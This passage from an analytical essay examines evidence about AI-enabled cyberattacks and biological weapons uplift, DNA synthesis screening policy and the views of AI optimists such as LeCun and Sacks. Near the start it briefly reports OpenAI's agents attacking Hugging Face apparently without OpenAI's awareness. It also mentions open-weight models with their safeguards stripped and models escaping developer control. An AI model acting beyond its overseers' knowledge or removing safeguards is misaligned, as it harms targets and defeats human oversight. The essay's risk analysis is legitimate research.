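Counts of newly found flaws are no better as a measure of defence. If the organisation that registered 10 serious flaws a month in 2025 and 36 in May 2026 used to repair all 10 and now repairs 25, it is working two and a half times as fast, but its list of unrepaired flaws grows by 11 every month. Whether its customers are safer depends on whether attackers find those 11 before they are repaired. The 11 unrepaired flaws may matter more than the 25 repaired ones if attackers have a comparable model. If they don't, the organisation has removed 25 weaknesses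 that someone might eventually have used.

To find out whether attackers or defenders are gaining, researchers would need to know how long serious flaws stay open at ordinary organisations and what share of them attackers exploit in that time. Companies would have to report failed attacks too, because successful defences usually get no publicity. Epoch AI's 21 organisations are also unusually well equipped, so they offer some evidence of what large technology companies do with a strong model, but hardly any about a school that installs updates once a year.

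The attack on Hugging Face provides the most evidence about how a defender fares, but even this evidence is ambiguous. The company detected the intrusion and fought it with a Chinese open-weight model. But according to Kahn, METR and Redwood Research concluded that the company overcame the attack only because many of the attacking agents stopped running. The investigators could not determine why the agents stopped, but they thought OpenAI had probably shut down the tests without realising what its agents were doing.

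## Trials and tests of AI help with biological weapons

Researchers can count cyberattacks, though poorly, but biological attacks are so rare that there are almost none to count. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says this is because most people don't want to be terrorists. The few who do seldom have the training and resources to make a lethal weapon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that a powerful model could supply the training. Researchers have looked for this kind of uplift in planning exercises, in written tests of virology, and in a laboratory where beginners tried to do the work themselves.

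### Why instructions may not be enough

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefence programme at George Mason University, is among the best-known researchers who doubt that lack of information is the main obstacle to making biological weapons. She has studied how poor organisation and missing tacit knowledge held back states and terrorist groups that wanted such weapons, as Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* explains. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that people who warn of "de-skilling", where technology lets untrained people do what once took an expert, overrate written knowledge and underrate how hard it is to carry work from one stage to the next and keep a capable team together. It recommends that governments disrupt weapons programmes' efforts to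 do these things instead of regulating each new technology by default.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists raised the older objection that a skilled searcher could already find much or all of the relevant information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that builds tests of AI's biological knowledge, told Transformer that asking one question and getting a complete answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. Götting's argument is stronger, because marginal risk depends on what a person would have found without the model, and most people would not have found everything that is online.

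The argument from tacit knowledge is harder to answer. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera writes, "Lab skills come from hands-on mentorship". The sequel, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds the problems of materials, equipment and the length of the process. If a plan has seven steps and each works half the time, the whole plan works less than 1% of the time. Olvera concludes that even with AI's help on some steps, an unskilled person's chances remain extremely low.

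The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the help is unimportant. Suppose a model raised the odds on two of the seven steps from 50% to 90%. The chance of finishing would rise from 0.8% to 2.5%. That is still low for any one person, but if a large number of people tried, about three times as many would succeed. The calculation also assumes one attempt at each step. Someone who could try every step twice would finish about 13% of the time without AI.

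History gives the sceptics some support. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, so this is only indirect evidence about biology, but it shows that money and scientists don't guarantee mass casualties. The case can't show whether a good adviser, human or artificial, would have caught the cult's mistakes.

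In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) say they think the term "tacit knowledge" makes several separate obstacles look like a single large one. They sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic handling takes days with supervision or weeks without it. Following a long protocol reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the easier skills, they cite the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer living systems. They also claim that the simplest route to causing harm requires only these easier skills.

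Those students had teachers and equipped laboratories, which someone working alone and in secret would lack. The claim about the simplest route matters more, but outsiders can't easily check it because the supporting details would themselves be dangerous. On the opposing side, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that models can already guide a motivated user to develop a biological weapon. Settling the disagreement requires testing what beginners can do in a laboratory, because classifying skills is not enough.

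### Planning exercises in 2024

The first well-known studies tested only planning. In early 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some using the web and a language model and others using only the web. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists the result as no significant uplift, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models had made no difference, a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed would still have occurred by chance 64% of the time.

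OpenAI ran a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students at about the same time. Graders scored their answers out of 10. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts the same year and also found no significant uplift.

These results can't show that the danger was imaginary, though people often cited them as evidence that it was. Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect, and RAND's participants lost time because the models refused some of their requests. The studies do make it unlikely that the models of early 2024 turned bad plans into good ones. In December 2024 researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and elsewhere reviewed the evidence and concluded that current models did "not pose an immediate risk".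 *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts that review with OpenAI's statement four months later that its models were approaching the point where they could substantially increase the likelihood of bioterrorism. Both judgements may have been reasonable at the time, since OpenAI was describing newer models.

### What the virology tests measure

Much of the alarm in 2025 came from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that SecureBio developed about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. The questions test the troubleshooting skill that sceptics say nobody can learn from a textbook. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in science, reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. SecureBio later gave the test to an unreleased OpenAI model,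 which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

Those results make it hard to argue that models have only textbook knowledge. But they come from models working alone, and a would-be attacker has to get the knowledge out of the model. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that beginners who took the test with AI's help scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% by themselves. The beginners did better than the experts, but scored only about half as high as the models did alone.

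The 28% comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI's research division, which gave 57 beginners a range of computer-based biology tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites the study's main finding that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that average accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. (The 4.16 comes from a statistical model, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) Beginners with AI therefore still got about five answers in six wrong, though an attacker might need only one correct answer at the point where he was stuck.

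Expert-written questions also contain much of the work already, because they describe the problem in the correct technical terms and include the facts that matter. A beginner looking at a ruined experiment may not know which facts those are. Reflection, an AI company that used part of the test on its own model, acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the test measures knowledge relevant to risk, not whether someone could carry out an attack.

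Some tests have become too easy. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory are the most relevant to real danger. A flat average score can therefore hide progress on those tasks, much as the saturated cyber tests hid progress in the spring of 2026.

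### 153 beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. One of the researchers recalled in a note for METR (2026) that the high test scores had left open whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory tasks that were otherwise beyond them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

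The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five safe tasks that represented parts of the process of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

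The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The comparison is very imprecise because so few participants succeeded. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, or 13 of 77 people.

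Hong and colleagues also calculated how often a trial of this size would detect a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, nine or ten people in the AI group (about 12%) would have finished, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, 13 people would have finished, and the trial would still have missed the effect about a quarter of the time. The team had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The result is good evidence against a gain that large, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

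The results across all five tasks suggest that AI helped somewhat more than the main result indicates. People with AI did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 53 of 77 succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even reduced success, but they put the probability of at least some benefit at about 86%. People with AI had also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

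If a 1.4-fold gain applied separately to each of three steps, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.7-fold. The trial showed no such rise in the core sequence, but it was too small to rule one out.

The results partly support both sides of the debate over tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected beginners to find cell culture hard because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half managed it with no AI and no teacher, which fits SecureBio's view that people can pick up basic skills in weeks. But so many participants failed the introductory task, measuring small volumes of liquid, that the team relaxed the passing standard on the second day. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a movement should look like.

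The trial could overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into a single project, so a lone attacker would have a harder time. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home, and ask an acquaintance for help, none of which the participants could do. The researchers warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

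### Bad advice and unskilled hands

Some readers took the trial as proof that beginners fail because they lack practical skill. SecureBio and RAND tested that interpretation by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports the results. The review focused on a task that began with choosing materials, a step participants could work out entirely at a computer.

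Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials and 12 completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials. By that count, about four in five people with sound information failed, seemingly for lack of manual skill. But the count included many people who had asked for several materials, of which only some were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used an unsuitable method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

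The reanalysis weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it. Of the 29 people who had the right plan, 17 still failed. The people who chose the right plan may also have been more careful in general, in which case their 41% success rate is too high an estimate for everyone else. The counts also cover only people with AI, so we can't tell from them whether the models caused more mistakes than a web search would have.

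Still, bad advice is an obstacle that can disappear with the next model release, while practical skill will improve slowly, if at all, as models get better. Joe Torres, one of the leaders of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they examined, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. SecureBio earns its income from studying this danger, so it has some interest in finding that the danger has grown. But anyone with the transcripts could easily test the claim by putting the same questions to a new model.

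### Newer models and trained users

Trials of mid-2025 models provide little evidence about the models of late 2026. No laboratory trial of the newer models appears to be finished, though the *Beam Model Technical Report* of November 2026 says that laboratory trials are under way. The report also describes a small planning trial that compared two 2026 models and found no statistically significant difference. Even a clear difference between them would not have answered the main question, which is how much either model adds to what people can do with the internet alone.

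AI may add more risk by helping trained people than by helping beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the biologists gained more than the students, although the difference could have been due to chance. Trained people are also more likely to succeed without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles everyone's chance of success. If 1,000 beginners try and their chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, one more succeeds on average. If 100 biologists try and theirs rises from 5% to 10%, five more do.

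Most evidence on skilled users comes from the companies that make the models and is based on written plans. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates earned an average of 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. A year earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 raised performance 2.53-fold and Sonnet 4 raised it 1.70-fold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* classes these figures as descriptive because no significance test accompanied them. The same survey lists two very small laboratory trials from 2025. Anthropic's had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The other had ten, and its results leaned in AI's favour but were inconclusive.

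A developer that runs its own trial chooses the task, the comparison group and the scoring method, and then decides what result would count as dangerous. Anthropic has two biological thresholds, one for help with known weapons and one for help with novel ones. In 2026 the company judged that its strongest models had reached the first but not the second.

Someone sceptical of AI's abilities can fairly object that a threshold is a rule for deciding when to add safeguards, and that reaching it does not mean anyone has observed a beginner build a weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help, which is a weaker claim than that the models do help. The low feasibility scores for plans made with Mythos 5.2 support Anthropic's decision not to declare the second threshold crossed. But a low average score doesn't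 show how many corrections each plan needs, and some may need only one.

The trials consistently show a gap between the knowledge models contain and what beginners can do with their help, but they don't show that the gap will last. It could close if models give better advice, if people get used to asking for it, or if the users are trained people, who need less help.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

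Governments can make a biological attack harder without waiting for that evidence. Many of the companies that sell made-to-order DNA to laboratories around the world already check who the customer is and compare each order against lists of dangerous sequences. In most places they do this voluntarily.

On 5 November 2026 the White House made the screening of synthetic DNA orders, previously voluntary, a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives this funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, confirm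 who their customers are, and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money. An attacker working alone would also fall outside it, unless his supplier screens everyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, collects American scientists' reactions. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall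 of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover the many machines already in use, and that synthesis is only one way to obtain dangerous DNA.

Mandatory gene synthesis screening has broader support than most measures in this field. In June 2026, an open letter called on Congress to require it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, Nobel laureates, security experts from both parties and the leaders of companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) presents the proposal as a rare point of agreement, "both pro-AI and pro-safety". Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill that would cover every supplier selling to American customers, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects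 American Biotech* notes with approval.

Guarding the things an attacker can't download makes sense if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that instructions were never the main obstacle. It also makes sense if Amodei is right that AI is removing the obstacle of expertise, because materials are then among the few obstacles left. More than 120 Australian signatories of a letter to their agriculture minister took the second view and called synthetic DNA "a physical chokepoint", according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan, who see no such chokepoint in AI itself, also favour better screening as part of their case for resilience. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate, so it can be improved without first settling the dispute about uplift.

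Self-interest also helps explain the support for mandatory screening. The AI companies that signed the letter were asking for rules on another industry that would make it easier to argue that their own models are safe to release. DNA companies that already screen lose business to rivals that don't, and a rule for everybody would remove that disadvantage. Gammack, who heads such a company, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons for the policy's momentum but lists regulatory capture among its risks, since established firms could shape the standards to suit themselves. The breadth of the coalition is therefore poor evidence of how well the measure will work, though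 none of this makes screening a bad idea.

The agreement also has limits. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that screening stops 95% of dangerous orders. Raising that to 99% would prevent eight successful orders a year if AI had increased attempts to 200, but fewer than one if there were still only 20. Someone who doubts uplift would therefore support cheap screening but object sooner as the cost rose. AI could also make screening less reliable. Gammack warns that most current systems flag sequences that resemble known threats, and that AI can help design sequences that work like a known threat without resembling it. Anyone who accepts that warning has reason to spend more on better screening tools and not to rely on screening alone. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics as well as deliberate ones.

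## What techno-optimists and accelerationists have said

Rules on screening DNA orders apply to laboratories and their suppliers, so someone who wants governments to leave AI alone can consistently support them. Rules for AI itself are more divisive. A *techno-optimist* expects technology, including AI, to bring far more good than harm if governments leave it largely free. An *accelerationist* wants AI development to go faster and opposes measures meant to slow it. People in both camps often mock predictions of catastrophe. Some of them think AI is overrated, but others expect machines to take over all paid work and are trying to make that happen sooner.

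### LeCun: language models are a dead end

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and now heads AMI Labs, which is building a different kind of AI, holds that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next word. Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025) reports that he called them a "dead end" for that purpose in July 2025. He still held this view after a year of rapid progress. On 16 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris that such models were very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

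He argues that language is simple compared with the physical world, which is noisy and continuous, so a system trained on text can become fluent without understanding what its words describe. CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) reports that he told a British parliamentary group in January 2026 that AI agents cannot predict the consequences of their actions before they act, and called this "a very bad way of designing systems". His alternative, which he began at Meta, learns from video by predicting what will happen next in an abstract summary of a scene, rather than predicting every pixel.

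LeCun may well be right about human-level intelligence, but catastrophic misuse requires much less. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, he granted that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Breaking into a computer network is largely a coding task, and GPT-6 Astra has already done it in AISI's hardest simulation. LeCun's criticism of agents is also a reason for caution, because an agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions is a hazard when it has access to other people's computers, however limited its understanding.

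His other main claim is that companies exaggerate the dangers to suppress open-weight models. He said this about Anthropic's espionage report in 2025 and repeated it on 22 November 2026, when he wrote that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers" since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to make open models illegal and stay in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports this alongside Amodei's statement in July that Anthropic had never advocated such a ban.

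The disagreement is partly about what counts as a ban. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the most capable open models might have trouble passing. LeCun could reasonably call the proposal a ban on the best open models, and Amodei could reasonably reply that the same safety standard applies to everyone.

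LeCun compares restrictions on open models to the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing. NDTV points out that the history is more complicated, since printers in Aleppo were already producing Arabic books in 1706. A bigger problem with the comparison is that an AI agent can carry out the attack it describes, which a book can't do. The comparison works better for biology, where a model mostly supplies information. However, the example of a security problem that LeCun gave at VivaTech was email, which brought spam and scams that people then fixed. French Tech Journal's account of the talk doesn't mention biological weapons.

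People did bring spam under control, but it took years, and many organisations did not have that long in October 2026, which security workers call "Black October". The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Reuters surveyed 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms, and many put the increase in break-ins at between 30% and 100%. On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. These figures are imprecise, because the firms used different baselines, sell help with break-ins, and often can't tell how much AI contributed to an attack.

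*What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) presents evidence for and against LeCun's view. Open-weight models with their safeguards removed now let unskilled people do serious damage. On the other hand, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike says that AI has produced no new kinds of attack and only applies great computing power to known ones. Even if Meyers is right and defenders eventually catch up, that does little to help the companies Sygnia turned away.

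LeCun told the British group that governments should regulate AI wherever it may seriously affect people's rights, but should leave research and development alone because rules there help large companies shut out small ones. His greatest fear is that a few companies' AI assistants will control what everyone reads. He also has a commercial reason to expect language models to fall short, because AMI Labs has bet that they will. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, has the opposite incentive. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", apparently in reaction to a claimed mathematical proof that nobody had yet verified.

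### Sacks: progress without a takeoff

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's chief AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post in full. Sacks accepted that AI was improving a great deal but rejected the idea of a *rapid takeoff*, in which one model improves itself, leaves every rival behind and quickly becomes superintelligent.

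David Sacks pointed out that five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking each other, which should have been impossible if one company's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. He also said that models were becoming more specialised and still needed people to set their goals, give them context and check their work. He expected open models to offer 80 to 90% of the capability for 10 to 20% of the cost, which would spread power further. He cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic" and that all this could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*.

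Close competition among the five companies is a good argument against the prediction that one of them would pull far ahead, because anyone can observe it. It is a weak argument against fast progress in general, since the rankings would look just as crowded if all five doubled their speed. Close competition also doesn't prevent misuse, because an attacker who can choose among five capable models has more options than one who depends on a single company.

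In May 2025, Sacks cited Anthropic's warnings about biological weapons as an example of turning a legitimate concern into the most sensational headline, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The 2024 planning trials gave him some basis for this criticism, though they had tested older models.

### Did his view of regulation depend on his view of AI?

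Sacks opposed AI regulation before he wrote the August post and kept opposing it after some of the post's main reasons had weakened. In June 2025 he told a conference, "We've got to let the private sector cook", as FedScoop's *White House AI czar on race with China* reports. His reasons, neither of which depends on how capable AI is, were that America had to out-innovate China and that America would never have come to dominate the internet under hundreds or thousands of fearful regulations.

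By June 2026 he took the danger of cyberattacks more seriously. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him placing Anthropic's Mythos "at the level of a cyber weapon". He still warned against an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the agency that approves American medicines, because he thought the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China. He also said there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe.

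Sacks did not oppose every intervention. When the Commerce Department's order that month led Anthropic to take two models offline, he publicly made the administration's case, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Anthropic said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. A company might well prefer a regular approval process to an order like that. Sacks seems to object most to a permanent agency that reviews every frontier model.

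Sacks gained a new argument in July, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that visitors see). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reports that Sacks called the result concerning and said America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal approval of new models. He warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

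In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Marcus answered that China was catching up, but not because America had too much AI regulation. He has a strong point about the past, since Congress had not passed a federal AI law. Axios adds that American regulators couldn't have controlled Moonshot's release of Kimi K3. That limits what American rules can achieve, but it also means dropping them would not have stopped the release.

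Sacks was mainly worried about future rules, and how much harm those rules would do depends on how they work. If government testing took two months and China did nothing similar, a US lead of six to nine months would shrink to between four and seven. The delay would stay at two months for each release, because companies could develop the next model while the last one waited, unless they submitted more models than the testers could handle.

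Sacks predicted such a queue in August, when he called Amodei's plans for federal oversight a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. Kahn (2026) objected in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that China already regulates some uses of AI more strictly than the United States. The restaurant comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But inspectors don't approve each new dish before a restaurant serves it, and a slow test would seriously hinder an industry that releases new models weeks apart.

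In the same exchange, Sacks wrote that Amodei believed frontier AI was too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". Sacks was now using AI's power as an argument against government control, whereas a year earlier he had cited the absence of a dominant AI to reassure people.

His account of the market had also changed. After Amodei and Sam Altman called for a slower pace in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead", since Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and didn't need anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he notes the companies' claim that AI's self-improvement was widening their lead. He said he couldn't see what they saw in their laboratories. But in August 2025 he had treated close competition among five companies as evidence against a takeoff, so by the same reasoning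 a widening lead would be evidence for one.

A company told to slow down would lose customers if its rival didn't slow down too. An antitrust exemption would let the two coordinate, but Sacks described that as permission to "form a cartel". He wanted to rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its products cause. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it works less well when a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model.

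Sacks became slightly more flexible in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would let a federal judge suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that some of these ideas "could be reasonable" if they applied only to true frontier companies.

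He objected to the bill's threshold, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller companies. If the cost halved every year, for example, a training run that costs $40 million today would cost $5 million in three years. This is a fair criticism of the draft, though much narrower than the complaint about a DMV, and Congress could address it by raising the threshold over time.

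On a podcast released on 7 November, after Democrats won Congress, Sacks predicted they would create a federal AI department and use it to censor models. He said this would be "infinitely more powerful" than earlier pressure on social media companies "because we're talking about superintelligence here".

Sacks's opposition to an AI regulator therefore did not depend on his 2025 assessment of AI. Throughout, he was concerned about competition with China and feared that government and large companies would control AI together. The second concern was already in the August 2025 post, and it becomes stronger as AI becomes more capable. To change his mind, someone would need to show that a regulator could be fast and hard to abuse, because more evidence of dangerous capabilities would probably not be enough.

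### Thierer and R Street: let people try things first

Free-market policy writers reach similar conclusions while relying even less on forecasts of AI's abilities. Thierer's (2023) *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, defends *permissionless innovation*, a general freedom to develop new technology without prior approval. Sacks used the same phrase about Kimi K3. The alternative is the *precautionary principle*, under which developers must wait for a regulator's approval.

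Thierer argues that the harm done by refusing permission is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the medicine or the job that was never created. He adds that developers learn by trial and error, and cites historians who believe regulation cut this learning short in nuclear power and advanced aviation. He also warns of "threat inflation", in which people describe a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested analysis would justify. For instance, calling every harm from social media "existential" draws attention away from threats to human survival.

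The argument works best where mistakes are small enough to learn from. A company can fix a faulty legal assistant after the first complaints, but a pandemic might leave no chance to correct the mistake. Thierer thinks precaution may be necessary in some cases, such as police use of facial recognition. He accepts that malicious uses of AI need a response, but he considers global bans unworkable because countries won't give up a capability that their adversaries are developing. He would rely on constant communication between governments and on *soft law* (informal norms and agreements), while the United States keeps up with its rivals' capabilities.

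In *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute applied this approach to the alarm of September 2026. He compared predictions of an AI catastrophe to the supposed Mayan prophecy for 2012 and wrote that companies "can and should feel free to self-regulate". His evidence included Anthropic's discovery that foreign adversaries had tried to use its models to build weapons. This shows that a company can police its own service, but it also confirms that people try to build weapons with AI. No company can watch what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

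Hyden concedes that companies may find it easier to agree on safety than to act together. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, made the same point more forcefully when he called the voluntary safety pact that President Trump and the leading companies had signed "no substitute for hard law" (Los Angeles Times, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

Other optimists question the motives of people who warn about AI. In *The death of humanity*, Messer (2026), a co-founder of Collective[i], wrote in October that most people who call AI dangerous "need it to be dangerous" because the danger makes them important. As support, Messer notes that American unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 4.5%, and that Anthropic's own economists found no detectable rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI. Those findings count against predictions of mass unemployment,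 but they don't show whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. The Anthropic study also fits poorly with Messer's theory, since a company that needed people to be frightened would have had little reason to publish it.

### Andreessen, Verdon and Mechanize: very powerful AI is good news

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save The World* in June 2023 and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. He expects programmers to supervise thousands of bots each and similar "armies" to spread to writing, medicine and law, according to May 2026 remarks reported in Common Dreams' *Big Tech GOP Donor Marc Andreessen Claims AI Better Than Human Workers*. His optimism therefore doesn't depend on AI being weak. It rests on his argument in the June essay that AI is code that people write and control, and that it has no more desire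 to kill anyone than a toaster has.

Andreessen took misuse more seriously, and accepted in the essay that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. He answered that hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and that governments should use AI for cyberdefence and biological defence. This is sensible, but the threat of prison does little to deter a foreign intelligence service or someone who expects to die in the attack. The events of October 2026 also suggest that attackers may adopt a new tool faster than many defenders.

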